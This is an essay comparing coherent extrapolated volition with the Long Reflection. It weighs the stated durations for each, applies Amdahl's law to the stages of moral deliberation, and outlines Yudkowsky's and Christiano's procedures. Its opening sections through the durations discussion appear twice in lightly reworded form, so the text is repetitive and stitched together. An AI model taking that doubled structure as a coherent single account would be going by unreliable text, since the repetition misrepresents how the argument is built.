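# Computing humanity's idealized values versus speeding up human moral deliberation with AI: which is faster, and does it matter?

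## Two ways to settle what AI should serve, and how long each is said to take

The makers of an AI system powerful enough to shape the far future would have to decide what it should serve. Two well-known proposals describe how they might find out. In one, a machine works out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and then acts on the answer. In the other, people do the thinking themselves, perhaps with a great deal of help from AI, before anyone makes a choice that later generations can't undo. Supporters' estimates of how long the two proposals would take range from weeks to a million years.

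Both proposals grew out of dissatisfaction with simpler ones, the simplest being to have the AI do whatever people now ask for. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) illustrates the problem with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A has followed his instructions but left him without the diamond. Fred lacks one fact. On larger questions, people may also lack arguments, experience and self-knowledge, and a powerful AI that took their requests literally could do far more damage than Fred's helper.

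Another simple idea is to write down the right moral principles and build them in, but the people who write them may get them wrong. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill gives Aristotle as one example in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, and MichaelA (2020) later collected the example with other passages in *Quotes about the long reflection*. Aristotle was very clever, morally serious and ahead of his time on many issues, yet he was sure that slavery was justified because some people could not have good lives without it. An AI built to his principles would have protected slavery, possibly for good. MacAskill thinks people today probably hold views just as bad without noticing.

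A list can also fail by leaving things out. Yudkowsky imagined human values as a sum of components, U₁(x) + U₂(x) + U₃(x) and so on, with hundreds of terms for the hundreds of drives in human psychology. Ten commandments would at best give the AI rough copies of the first ten terms, and nothing at all from U₁₁ onwards. Such an AI might keep everybody safe and take away their liberty, because liberty was not on the list. (He added that human minds don't really run on utility functions, so even this picture flatters the list.)

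### The two proposals

Indirect normativity means giving an AI a procedure for finding out what is worth pursuing, instead of a list of values. Proponents hope a decent procedure will reveal mistakes by its designers that a list would preserve.

Yudkowsky's version is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. A person's extrapolated volition is what that person would want with more knowledge, more thinking time and better self-knowledge. CEV applies the idea to all of humankind, working from models of people's minds, and has the AI act on the wishes that people would share. In Yudkowsky's words, it is what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and if we "had grown up farther together". Coherence depends on how strong and clear preferences are, as well as how many people hold them, so a muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to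 a strong, clear one held by 10%. Where the extrapolated wishes differ widely, the AI should leave the options open.

Yudkowsky meant CEV to be more provisional than a machine that prints out the correct morality. He described the purpose of the first version as "to ask what solution we want", and the answer might be a constitution, a legislature or a different kind of AI. The answer might also be that people, on reflection, don't want CEV at all, in which case it should shut itself down. His best guess was that CEV would give humanity a breathing space in which to grow up. One-shot extrapolation, by contrast, means computing idealized values in a single run and acting on the output without waiting for people to do the reflecting. It is the simplest form of the machine route and has the best claim to be quick.

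The other proposal is the Long Reflection. MacAskill discussed it in interviews in 2018, and his fellow philosopher Toby Ord discussed it more fully in *The Precipice* (2020). Ord's strategy for humanity, which *What is existential security?* reproduces from the book, has three phases. First, humanity reaches existential security, where its long-term potential is safe from catastrophe. Then it considers, without rushing, what kind of future to build. Finally, it builds that future.

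The process should end in a goal that people with very different values can all support. MacAskill allowed that some disagreements might never go away, and that the result might then be a compromise, with part of civilization devoted to art and flourishing in the ordinary sense and other parts to pure bliss. In the meantime, he wanted as little lock-in as possible, meaning as few choices of values that later generations cannot in practice reverse. He thought people should commit only to improvements that look good on almost any moral view, such as better empirical knowledge or a greater capacity for empathy.

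In the second of his 2018 interviews, MacAskill considered a world where obedient AIs run the economy and someone simply tells them to figure out what is right and do it. He called that reckless, even though he is sympathetic to the view that there are moral truths to be found. He would rather have the AIs do moral philosophy, offer arguments and perhaps create new moral experiences for people to learn from, while people keep the judgments about right and wrong, or hand them over very gradually. In this approach, called AI-accelerated deliberation, AI does part of the work but people still form and adopt the conclusions. Both routes can involve an enormous amount of machine reasoning, but they differ in whether real people have to reach the conclusion themselves before anyone acts on it.

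### Before or after superintelligence

The length of a Long Reflection depends heavily on whether it comes before or after superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. The thinking would go at something like human speed without superintelligence, but most of it might take very little time with it. The early accounts were vague about which would come first.

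The question came up again in July 2026, when Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, suggested a replacement for the Long Reflection, on the grounds that humans have flaws that more thinking time alone won't fix. In the discussion below the post he asked Ord which order he had meant. Ord's reply, in the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, was that he had envisaged the reflection as coming before superintelligence and thought that MacAskill had too. Building superintelligence is risky, and Ord sees no need to run the risk while the reflection is going on. In a well-managed world, he wrote, people would develop lots of narrower and safer tools instead, and he named Wikipedia, theorem provers and the mathematics program Mathematica as the kind of thing he had in mind. They would hold back only the radical technologies and choices until they could show that the risk was low or unavoidable,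 or had found a safer version. (He complained that critics such as the economist Robin Hanson attack a ban on all new technology, which he and MacAskill never proposed.)

Ord knows best what he himself meant, but his memory of MacAskill's view fits less well with what MacAskill said in 2018. The passages that MichaelA collected place the reflection in a world with "vast intelligence compared to what we have now". That phrase could refer to enhanced humans, and the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, mentioned improved cognitive ability when it described the idea in its research agenda. But in the second interview, the host, Lucas Perry, described a sequence in which researchers solve the technical problem of controlling AI on the way to human-level AI and perhaps superintelligence, and the long reflection follows. MacAskill agreed, and said that then "comes the million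 years of philosophy". On balance, the 2018 transcripts suggest that very advanced AI would already exist during the reflection, though MacAskill never explicitly specified superintelligence.

Both versions are still in use. In the same 2026 discussion, Dai pointed to a newer idea, viatopia, which another commenter described as a world that will almost certainly reflect well and then act on the result. Its proponents explicitly place it after superintelligence and present it as a generalization of the Long Reflection. A duration quoted for "the Long Reflection" is therefore ambiguous unless the version is specified.

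### The stated durations

Writers who expect AI to do most of the thinking give much shorter estimates than the early ones. Aldred (2024) noted in a footnote to *Long Reflection Reading List* that the original discussions suggested 10,000 years or more, while participants in more recent, private discussions took seriously the possibility that weeks would be enough. He added that wall-clock (calendar) time is probably not the most useful measure, because many very fast AIs would do most of the work. Two years later, a blogger with colleagues at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued in *For A Deep Reflection* that as computing gets cheaper and AI improves, AI-assisted reflection might at some point achieve more in a few years than humans could in 1,000.

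There is less evidence about how long the machine route would take. Yudkowsky expected that programmers could write and adjust a satisfactory first version over a period of years. In 2024 a contributor to LessWrong, a web forum where people have debated CEV at length, wrote as a rough guess that it would be somewhat surprising if present-day humans needed even a hundred years to devise a working version of CEV or something like it.

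| Who and when | Stated duration | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2004 | Years | Programmers write and adjust the first version of CEV |
| MacAskill, January 2018, in MichaelA | 10,000 years | Perhaps ten billion people take part; extinction risk is close to zero |
| MacAskill, September 2018, in MichaelA | Perhaps a million years | Existential security comes first; AI may supply arguments |
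| Ord, 2020, in *The Precipice* | Centuries or more | Existential security comes first; ordinary life and progress go on |
| Aldred, 2024, on private discussions | Possibly weeks | Many very fast AIs do most of the thinking |
| LessWrong contributor, 2024 | Probably under a hundred years | Present-day humans devise a correct version of CEV or something like it |
| Ord, 2026, in *The Long (Self-)Correction* | Ideally thousands of years, with millions as an upper bound | Before superintelligence |
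| *For A Deep Reflection*, 2026 | A few years, for more progress than humans could make in 1,000 | AI can automate cognitive labour |

It would be a mistake to read down the middle column as if these were competing estimates of one quantity.

MacAskill's figure of 10,000 years is mainly a claim about how long humanity could spend on moral deliberation without losing much of its future. He compared it to the time a person might spend thinking before choosing a career, and argued that it is almost nothing against a future of billions of years. This holds even for a future of one billion years, in which 10,000 years correspond to about seven hours of an eighty-year life. The comparison doesn't show how much time moral philosophy needs, which could turn out to be much less than 10,000 years, or more.

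Ord's upper bound is also based on the losses that delay would cause. He calculates that after millions of years of delay, humanity would begin to lose appreciable fractions of its possible future, regardless of how much progress philosophers were making. His "thousands of years" is closer to an estimate of how long the work itself would take. He is optimistic because of the moral progress of the last three thousand years, and thinks that if people remove the traps and give the process long enough, they should succeed. Yet he points out that for much of that time only a tiny and scattered number of people were free to think about such questions. A world with millions of full-time thinkers might make faster progress even without AI, so the historical record is a weak guide to the pace.

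The Deep Reflection figure is a rate, and if "a few years" means three, each calendar year would have to yield more than 330 years of unaided human progress. The essay gives no date for when this becomes possible and no amount of progress that would be enough. Someone who agrees with Ord that the job takes thousands of years would want several such periods. Fitting 10,000 years of human reflection into ten weeks would require a far greater speed-up, of about 52,000 times. Nobody in these sources claims that the short version would contain as much thinking as the long one. The discussions behind the "weeks" estimate were private, so there is no public argument to check, and I would not put much weight on it.

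## Two ways to settle what AI should serve, and how long each is said to take

If an AI system became powerful enough to shape the far future, its makers would have to decide what it should serve. Two well-known proposals describe how they might find out. In one, a machine works out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, then acts on the answer. In the other, people do the thinking themselves, perhaps with a great deal of help from AI, before anyone makes a choice that later generations can't undo. Supporters of the two proposals have said they would take anywhere from weeks to a million years.

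Both proposals grew out of dissatisfaction with simpler ones. The simplest is to have the AI do whatever people now ask for. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) illustrates the problem with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, when it is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A has followed his instructions but left him without the diamond. Fred is missing one fact. On larger questions, people may also be missing arguments, experience and self-knowledge, and a powerful AI that took their requests literally could do far more harm than Fred's helper.

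Another simple idea is to write down the right moral principles and build them in, but whoever writes them may get them wrong. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill discusses this worry in an interview, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). One of his examples, later collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), is Aristotle, who was very clever, morally serious and ahead of his time on many issues, but was sure that slavery was acceptable because some people could not have good lives without it. An AI built to Aristotle's principles would have protected slavery, possibly forever. MacAskill thinks people today probably hold views just as bad without noticing.

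A list can also fail by leaving things out. Yudkowsky imagined human values as a sum of components, U₁(x) + U₂(x) + U₃(x) and so on, with hundreds of terms for the hundreds of drives in human psychology. Ten commandments would at best give the AI rough copies of the first ten terms, and nothing at all from U₁₁ onwards. Such an AI might keep everybody safe and take away their liberty, because liberty was not on the list. (He added that human minds don't really run on utility functions, so even this picture flatters the list.)

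### The two proposals

Another approach, indirect normativity, is to give an AI a procedure for finding out what is worth pursuing, instead of a list of values. Its proponents hope that a decent procedure will reveal the designers' mistakes, which a list would preserve.

Yudkowsky's proposal for computing humanity's idealized values is called coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. A person's extrapolated volition is what that person would want with more knowledge, more thinking time and better self-knowledge. If Fred chooses box A because he wrongly believes it holds a diamond that is actually in box B, his extrapolated volition is to choose box B. CEV applies this idea to all of humankind, using models of people's minds, and has the AI act on the wishes that people would share. Yudkowsky defined it as humanity's wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were"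 and "had grown up farther together". Coherence depends on how strong and clear a preference is, as well as how many people hold it, so a muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Where the extrapolated wishes vary widely, the AI should leave the options open.

Yudkowsky intended CEV as a provisional step, not a machine that prints out the correct morality. He described the purpose of the first version as "to ask what solution we want", and the answer might be a constitution, a legislature or a different kind of AI. If people, on reflection, didn't want CEV at all, it should shut itself down. His best guess was that CEV would give humanity a breathing space in which to grow up. One-shot extrapolation, by contrast, means computing idealized values in a single run and acting on the output without waiting for people to do the reflecting. It is the simplest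 form of the machine route and has the strongest case for being fast.

The other proposal is the Long Reflection. MacAskill discussed it in interviews in 2018, and fellow philosopher Toby Ord treated it more fully in *The Precipice* (2020). *What is existential security?* reproduces the book's three-phase strategy for humanity. In the first phase, humanity reaches existential security, a condition in which its long-term potential is safe from catastrophe. In the second, the Long Reflection, it takes its time considering what kind of future to build. It starts building that future in the third.

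The deliberation should end in a goal that people with very different values can all support. MacAskill allowed that some disagreements might never go away, in which case the result might be a compromise where part of civilization pursues art and flourishing in the ordinary sense and other parts pursue pure bliss. In the meantime, he wanted as little lock-in as possible, meaning few choices of values that later generations cannot in practice reverse. He thought people should commit only to improvements that look good on almost any moral view, such as better empirical knowledge or a greater capacity for empathy.

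In the second of his 2018 interviews, MacAskill considered a world where obedient AIs run the economy and someone simply tells them to work out what is right and do it. He called that reckless, even though he is sympathetic to the view that there are moral truths to find. He would rather have the AIs do moral philosophy, offer arguments and perhaps create new moral experiences for people to learn from, while people keep the judgments about right and wrong or hand them over very gradually. In this kind of AI-accelerated deliberation, AI does part of the work, but people still form and adopt the conclusions. Both routes can involve an enormous amount of machine reasoning, but they differ on whether real people have to reach the conclusion themselves before anyone acts on it.

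### Before or after superintelligence

The length of a Long Reflection depends heavily on whether it comes before or after superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. The thinking would go at something like human speed without superintelligence, but most of the reasoning might take very little time with it. The early accounts were vague about which would come first.

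The question came up again in July 2026, when Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, suggested a replacement for the Long Reflection, on the grounds that humans have flaws that more thinking time alone won't fix. In the discussion below the post he asked Ord which order he had meant. Ord's reply, in the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, was that he had envisaged the reflection as coming before superintelligence and thought that MacAskill had too. Building superintelligence is risky, and Ord sees no need to run that risk. In a well-managed world, he wrote, people would develop lots of narrower and safer tools instead, and he named Wikipedia, theorem provers and the mathematics program Mathematica as the kind of thing he had in mind. They would hold back only the radical technologies and choices, until they could show that the risk was low or unavoidable, or had found a safer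 version. (He complained that critics such as the economist Robin Hanson attack a ban on all new technology, which he and MacAskill never proposed.)

Ord is the authority on his own view, but his memory of MacAskill's is harder to reconcile with what MacAskill said in 2018. The passages that MichaelA collected place the reflection in a world with "vast intelligence compared to what we have now". That phrase could refer to enhanced humans, and the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, did mention improved cognitive ability when it described the idea in its research agenda. But in the second interview, the host, Lucas Perry, described a sequence in which researchers solve the technical problem of controlling AI on the way to human-level AI and perhaps superintelligence, and the long reflection follows. MacAskill agreed, and said that then "comes the million years of philosophy".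 On balance, the 2018 transcripts suggest that very advanced AI would already exist during the reflection, though MacAskill never quite said superintelligence.

Both versions of the Long Reflection are still in use, so a duration quoted for it is ambiguous unless the version is specified. In the same 2026 discussion, Dai pointed to a newer idea called viatopia. Another commenter described it as a world that will almost certainly reflect well and then act on the result. Its proponents explicitly place it after superintelligence and present it as a generalization of the Long Reflection.

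### The stated durations

Writers who expect AI to do most of the thinking give much shorter estimates than the early ones. In a footnote to *Long Reflection Reading List*, Aldred (2024) wrote that the original discussions suggested 10,000 years or more, but that participants in more recent, private discussions took seriously the possibility of weeks. He added that calendar time is probably not the most useful measure, because many very fast AIs would do most of the work. *For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 blog post, argues that AI-assisted reflection might at some point achieve more in a few years than humans could in 1,000, because computing costs are falling and AI is improving.

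There is less evidence about how long the machine route would take. Yudkowsky expected that programmers could write and adjust a satisfactory first version over a period of years. In 2024 a contributor to the web forum LessWrong offered a rough guess that it would be somewhat surprising if present-day humans needed even a hundred years to devise a working version of CEV or something like it.

| Who and when | Stated duration | Conditions |
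|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2004 | Years | Programmers write and adjust the first version of CEV |
| MacAskill, January 2018, in MichaelA | 10,000 years | Perhaps ten billion people take part; extinction risk is close to zero |
| MacAskill, September 2018, in MichaelA | Perhaps a million years | Existential security comes first; AI may supply arguments |
| Ord, 2020, in *The Precipice* | Centuries or more | Existential security comes first; ordinary life and progress go on |
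| Aldred, 2024, on private discussions | Possibly weeks | Many very fast AIs do most of the thinking |
| LessWrong contributor, 2024 | Probably under a hundred years | Present-day humans devise a correct version of CEV or something like it |
| Ord, 2026, in *The Long (Self-)Correction* | Ideally thousands of years, with millions as an upper bound | Before superintelligence |
| *For A Deep Reflection*, 2026 | A few years, for more progress than humans could make in 1,000 | AI can automate cognitive labour |

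It would be a mistake to read down the middle column as if these were competing estimates of one quantity.

MacAskill's figure of 10,000 years is mainly a claim about how long humanity could deliberate without giving up much of its future. He compared it to the time a person might spend thinking before choosing a career, and argued that it is almost nothing next to a future of billions of years. The arithmetic supports this, since 10,000 years of a billion-year future correspond to about seven hours of an eighty-year life. But the comparison doesn't show how much time moral philosophy needs, which could be a good deal less than 10,000 years, or more.

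Ord's upper bound is also based on the losses from delay. He calculates that after millions of years, humanity would begin to lose appreciable fractions of its possible future, however much progress philosophers had made. His "thousands of years" is closer to an estimate of how long the philosophical work would take. He is optimistic because of humanity's progress over the last three thousand years, and thinks people should succeed if they remove the traps and give the process long enough. But he also points out that for much of that time only a tiny, scattered number of people were free to think about such questions. A world with millions of full-time thinkers might progress faster even without AI, so the historical record is a weak guide to the pace.

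The Deep Reflection figure is a rate of progress. If "a few years" means three, each calendar year would have to yield more than 330 years' worth of unaided human progress. The blogger doesn't say when this would become possible or how much progress would be enough. If the job takes thousands of years, as Ord thinks, it would need several such periods. Doing it in weeks would require a much higher rate, since fitting 10,000 years of human reflection into ten weeks takes a speed-up of about 52,000 times. Aldred did not claim that the short version would contain as much thinking as the long one. The discussions behind the weeks figure were private, so there is no public argument to check, and the figure deserves little weight for now.

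The LessWrong guess covers only designing a procedure, not building it, running it, checking the answer or persuading other people to accept it. Another participant in the same exchange thought it most likely that nothing fits the description of CEV, in which case it could never be produced. Yudkowsky mentioned longer periods, such as having a person think for a year or grow up for fifty, but those years pass inside the AI's model of the person and don't measure how long the computer takes.

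The estimates also have different starting points. Ord's begins once humanity is safe, which could take a long time. The Deep Reflection estimate begins when AI can automate cognitive labour, and the LessWrong one begins now, with people alive today working without such AI. Comparing "under a hundred years" for CEV with "thousands of years" for the Long Reflection also means comparing the time to design a procedure with the time to carry one out. If AI could do a thousand years of moral philosophy in a few years, it could presumably help the designers of CEV too.

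## What it means for a way of settling values to be fast

The duration of a project can be measured in wall-clock time or in thinking time. Wall-clock time is ordinary calendar time. Thinking time is the amount of reasoning done, measured in the years one unaided person would need to do it. If a thousand AIs, each ten times as fast as a person, work on a moral question for one year of wall-clock time, they do 10,000 years of thinking.

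That is still far less thinking than MacAskill's 10,000 years would contain, because his are calendar years with perhaps ten billion people alive. If only one person in a thousand worked on moral questions full-time, humanity would do 100 billion person-years of thinking in that period.

It also matters whether the extra thinking comes from more AIs or from faster ones. A thousand copies can look into a thousand objections at once, but if an argument has fifty steps and each builds on the last, extra copies won't finish it any sooner. In the example above, the thinking adds up to 10,000 years, but no single chain of reasoning can be longer than a person could work through in ten. A serial step is one that must wait for the step before it and that extra computers or people cannot shorten. Faster hardware may still shorten a serial step that takes place in a machine, but probably not one that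 takes place in somebody's head.

People also measure speed to different endpoints. Some measure the time until there is a first answer that someone could act on in at least one decision. Others measure the time until further reflection would no longer change the answer, or until the people bound by it accept it. An AI might produce a usable answer on the first afternoon, revise it for ten years, and never persuade most of humanity. In practice, the useful endpoint is actionable values, meaning values definite and accepted enough for an AI or a government to act on in a given decision.

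### Five stages

Either route has to get through the same five stages, though the work in each is different.

| Stage | Computing idealized values | AI-accelerated deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Devising the procedure | Designers choose how to model people, idealize their wishes and combine them | People choose who takes part, what the AIs may do and how to close a question |
| Running it | A machine computes the extrapolated wishes | People reason, argue and gain experience with AI help |
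| Checking the result | People look for errors in the models and the method | People look for bad arguments and slanted advice |
| Adopting it | People decide whether to let an AI act on the output | People come to hold the conclusions, and institutions act on them |
| Correcting it later | Someone reruns or overrides the computation | Later generations reopen the question |

Supporters of the machine route usually count the time to devise the procedure, and sometimes the time to run it, but leave out checking and adoption. One-shot extrapolation also omits later correction, unless the designers build it in. People who expect AI to shorten the Long Reflection to years or weeks are mostly counting the time to run it. They tend to leave out the time to set it up and, more seriously, the time for billions of people to adopt the results. The older, longer estimates do allow for adoption, since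 Ord and MacAskill wanted the process to end in broad agreement.

Setting up a reflection involves difficult choices. In a comment under Aldred's reading list, Lukas Gloor imagines a person in a comfortable retreat with a superintelligent adviser, who can run simulated conversations and experiments on copies of the person's mind. Someone has to decide whether to let other people in. Years of isolation could distort the person's judgment, but so could affection for companions. Someone also has to decide whether the person may enhance their own mind, and whether to trust the resulting person's judgment. Even a neutral adviser needs some method of doing philosophy, and the choice of method will affect its advice.

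The problems Dai describes in *The Long (Self-)Correction* would make this stage much longer. He thinks humans lack a workable moral framework, are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and don't realize how bad they are. Fixing those flaws would take a long time and might fail, and he wants it done before anyone builds very powerful AI. If he is right, most of the wait on either route comes before the procedure starts.

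Checking and adoption can be slow even when people want to move quickly. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AIs that do moral philosophy should take over most high-stakes decisions, partly because humans may be too slow to cope with rapid technological change. But it also proposes that the AIs first prove themselves on lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and that people then make the big decisions in consultation with AI for a period. The post doesn't say how long either stage should last, but it would be hard to learn much about how well an AI runs a company in less than a year or two.

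Bentham's Bulldog also doubts that people would believe an AI whose moral conclusions differed from their own, or would do much about those conclusions if they did. The post gives this as a reason to hand over the decisions. This doubt also suggests that getting people to agree first would take a long time.

### Amdahl's law

A result from computing shows how much these slow stages matter. Amdahl (1967) argued that connecting many processors would speed up computers much less than some engineers hoped. About 40% of the instructions computers executed were for housekeeping, such as organizing data, and this work seemed to have to be done one step at a time. A special-purpose machine might halve that share, but he thought it highly improbable that anyone could cut it to a third of its size. That limited the speedup to five to seven times, however many processors worked on the rest.

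His paper contained no equations, but the principle is now usually written as a formula. Suppose that settling some set of values would take T₀ years without AI. AI can't speed up a share s of the process, and it makes the rest go a times faster. The total time is then

T = s·T₀ + (1 − s)·T₀/a

This example uses a T₀ of 300 years purely for illustration. If s is 10% and AI makes everything except the fixed part go 1,000 times faster, the fixed part takes 30 years and the rest takes about three months. If s is 1%, the total is about 3.3 years. The table gives totals for other values.

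| Speed-up of the rest (a) | s = 10% | s = 1% | s = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57 years | 33 years | 30 years |
| 100 | 33 years | 6 years | 3.3 years |
| 1,000 | 30 years | 3.3 years | 7 months |
| 1,000,000 | 30 years | 3 years | Under 4 months |

With a fixed share of 10%, replacing AI that is 1,000 times faster with AI that is a million times faster saves about 14 weeks out of 30 years. Reducing the fixed share to 1% saves 27 years. The AI's speed matters at first, as the step from 10 to 100 shows, but matters little once a is well above 1/s. Whether AI could turn centuries of moral progress into years therefore depends mostly on s, and none of the published durations comes with a value for it. The most extreme ones imply a tiny value. To fit 10,000 years of reflection into ten weeks, all the steps that AI can't speed up would have to take less than ten weeks in total, even if the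 AI were infinitely fast.

Human attention, the turnover of generations and the timetables of institutions are the obvious candidates for the fixed share, though what belongs in it is an empirical question. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay about AI that speeds up AI research, points out that more intelligence can't bring forward an election whose date is set by a constitution, or turn two strangers into old friends in a weekend. Human review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic once AI was helping its engineers produce much more code.

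Slow steps can also fall behind events. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill co-wrote, argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a decade while people still think and learn at their old pace. The paper compares this to a century of ordinary progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In such a decade, people who spent 3.3 years reflecting would have to cope with about 33 years' worth of new technology in that time.

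### How well the law fits moral thinking

The formula adds the fixed part to the rest, which assumes that one must finish before the other starts. In practice people could check early results while the AIs were still working on later ones. With s at 10% and a at 1,000, though, this overlap saves three months at most, because the AI's part is already so short. It would help much more to overlap the slow human steps that don't depend on one another. A national consultation may take two years whatever anyone does, but fifty countries can hold theirs in the same two years.

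The fixed share may also shrink. Amdahl noted that engineers had repeatedly overcome bottlenecks, though it was hard to see in advance how they would do it. Anthropic responded to the increase in code partly with an automated reviewer, and estimated from past records that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Code is a favourable case, because people eventually notice a bug when something breaks but might never notice a mistaken moral conclusion. AI-accelerated deliberation also can't reduce the fixed share to zero, because people still have to decide for themselves whether to accept the conclusions.

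The speedup also depends on how much people can gain by moving onto the remaining work. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) built an economic model of research as a set of tasks in which slow ones hold back the rest. In one version, if infinitely capable AI takes over 90% of the tasks that human researchers now do, progress per dollar speeds up by at most 225 times. If it takes over only 25% of them, the limit is four times. Amdahl's law would allow only a tenfold gain if a tenth of the original work stayed at its old pace. Most of the difference between 225 and ten arises because Jones lets a laboratory move its whole budget onto the tasks that AI can't do. If spending on each of those tasks stayed the same, his equations would give a limit of 15. For moral reflection, extra money could pay for more philosophers to check arguments, but it couldn't give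 a voter more hours to make up her mind.

The best-known objection to Amdahl's law is that it assumes people run the same problem on a bigger machine. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 times on a machine with 1,024 processors, in three physical simulations where the serial share was between 0.4 and 0.8%. Amdahl's formula would have predicted roughly 110 to 200 times. Gustafson's users ran bigger problems, with finer detail, in about the same time, and the serial part hardly grew.

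Reflection could work like this too. In the 300-year example with a fixed share of 10%, the AIs would finish their part in about three months. If they kept going for the full 30 years, they would do the equivalent of 30,000 years of the original process's work instead of 270. The answer would arrive no earlier, but it would rest on over a hundred times more thinking. So Amdahl's law is better for estimating when an answer will arrive, and Gustafson's argument is better for estimating how much thinking could go into it by then. The rate of progress claimed in *For A Deep Reflection* fits Gustafson's argument better. But that argument depends on the serial part staying small as the problem grows, which is doubtful if people have to read and weigh what the AIs produce. Anthropic's staff found that AI gave them far more ideas and tools than they could pursue.

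T₀ may not even exist. Gloor thinks there are probably no moral facts by which people could tell that they had finished reflecting. Without such facts, a person might never stop feeling uncertain and so never finish, or might reach a different conclusion after a small change in the procedure. How long reflection takes also depends on how open-minded the person chooses to be. Someone who guards their existing convictions will finish early, and someone who has already made up their mind has nothing left to do, so a short reflection isn't necessarily an efficient one. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, whom Aldred quotes, doubts that reflection is a distinct phase and suggests it could continue into the deep future as new questions come up.

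### Answers to one question and answers to everything

People can settle particular moral questions even if reflection as a whole never finishes. To act well in a given decision, they need to know which option is best, or at least which ones are acceptable, but they don't need a complete moral theory. On most moral views, nobody should release an engineered plague, and a government can act on that today. Gloor points out that anyone who sets up a reflection has to make difficult judgment calls before it starts. If people are competent to make those, he asks, why can't they form some of their other moral convictions just as early?

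Other decisions depend on the points where moral theories disagree. Bentham's Bulldog gives an example from population ethics, the study of how to value lives that may or may not come into existence. On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of its members' welfare. On critical-level views, an extra happy life makes the world better only if its welfare is above a threshold. If the best way to maximize total welfare is to create enormous numbers of barely happy lives, the ideal future on a critical-level view might have only about 1% of the value possible on the total view, and the total view's ideal future might be worse than nothing on a critical-level view. A civilization deciding how to fill distant galaxies would soon have to take a side or find a compromise.

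It can put that decision off, however, and delay is much easier to defend than either theory. So either route could produce the first actionable values long before a complete theory. Yudkowsky thought CEV's first output might be something like a constitution. How much a partial answer is worth depends on whether people can still correct it. A temporary rule about who may claim resources in space is a good stopgap if a later generation can repeal it. But if the first claimants become too powerful for anyone to remove, the rule will have settled much of the larger question by accident.

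## How an extrapolated volition would be computed, and whether that is a shortcut

One-shot extrapolation looks quick because a machine would do the thinking, but how much time it would save depends on what the machine has to compute. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper describes the steps, though he warned that it covered what he wanted to build and not how to build it.

### Yudkowsky's procedure

The AI would begin with a model of each person's mind. Yudkowsky allowed for anything from a complete readout of the brain to a rough sketch, depending on how much detail the later steps needed. He thought only a generally intelligent AI could do this, not an ordinary program.

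The AI would then work out what each person would think after certain upgrades. His examples were giving the person new knowledge, a year to think, and fifty years to grow up. The upgrades also reflect the person's wish to be better. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, when the real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate anyone, a wish that would get stronger over the years. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the murder is not part of Fred's volition.

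People also change one another's minds, and the AI has to model that too. Yudkowsky didn't want to extrapolate the person you would become if you made all your decisions alone in a padded cell. Because people influence one another, the AI can't finish extrapolating one person before it starts on the next, which makes the work much harder to divide up.

The next step is the search for agreement, which spread and muddle can both hinder. Spread is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated volition is. For example, the AI may be able to predict only a 30% chance that you'll want a banana tomorrow, because of quantum randomness, missing facts or a calculation that is too long to do. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want the banana if they got it but would complain if they didn't. A faster computer reduces spread when the cause is a long calculation, but it can't remove quantum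 randomness or make a contradictory wish consistent.

Coherence is strong agreement between many volitions that have little spread or muddle, with no strong opposition. Yudkowsky wanted coherence to be easier to block than to create. If there were an 80% chance that our distant descendants would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we couldn't understand, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Later in the same paper, he moved these rules out of the core of the proposal because they might make the first version too hard to replace. When spread and muddle get too high, the AI must leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess.

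Finally, the first version of the procedure computes what method of extrapolation people would want, and that method can replace it. This may take several rounds, since people who knew more might define wisdom differently, and becoming wiser by that definition might lead them to change it again. Each round needs the result of the previous one, so the rounds must run one after another however many computers are available. Yudkowsky didn't say how many rounds to expect. He thought different starting versions might settle into different final ones, and he didn't much mind, provided the result was a nice place to live.

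### A deliberation that nobody runs

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2012) proposed a version of indirect normativity in which the deliberation never has to take place. He thought *A formalization of indirect normativity* gave the first precise specification of a goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences, though he didn't claim to have solved the problem of controlling AI.

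The definition starts from a mathematical model of one person's brain. It places that person in a hypothetical environment with an unlimited computer, whose behaviour can be specified exactly, for instance as a version of Python with infinite memory. The person can think for as long as they like, build pleasant surroundings, and create a community of copies or other people to help. At the end they output a number, U, which is the utility that the real AI tries to maximize. U can depend on what the AI does, because the people inside can simulate the AI and its world and score the result.

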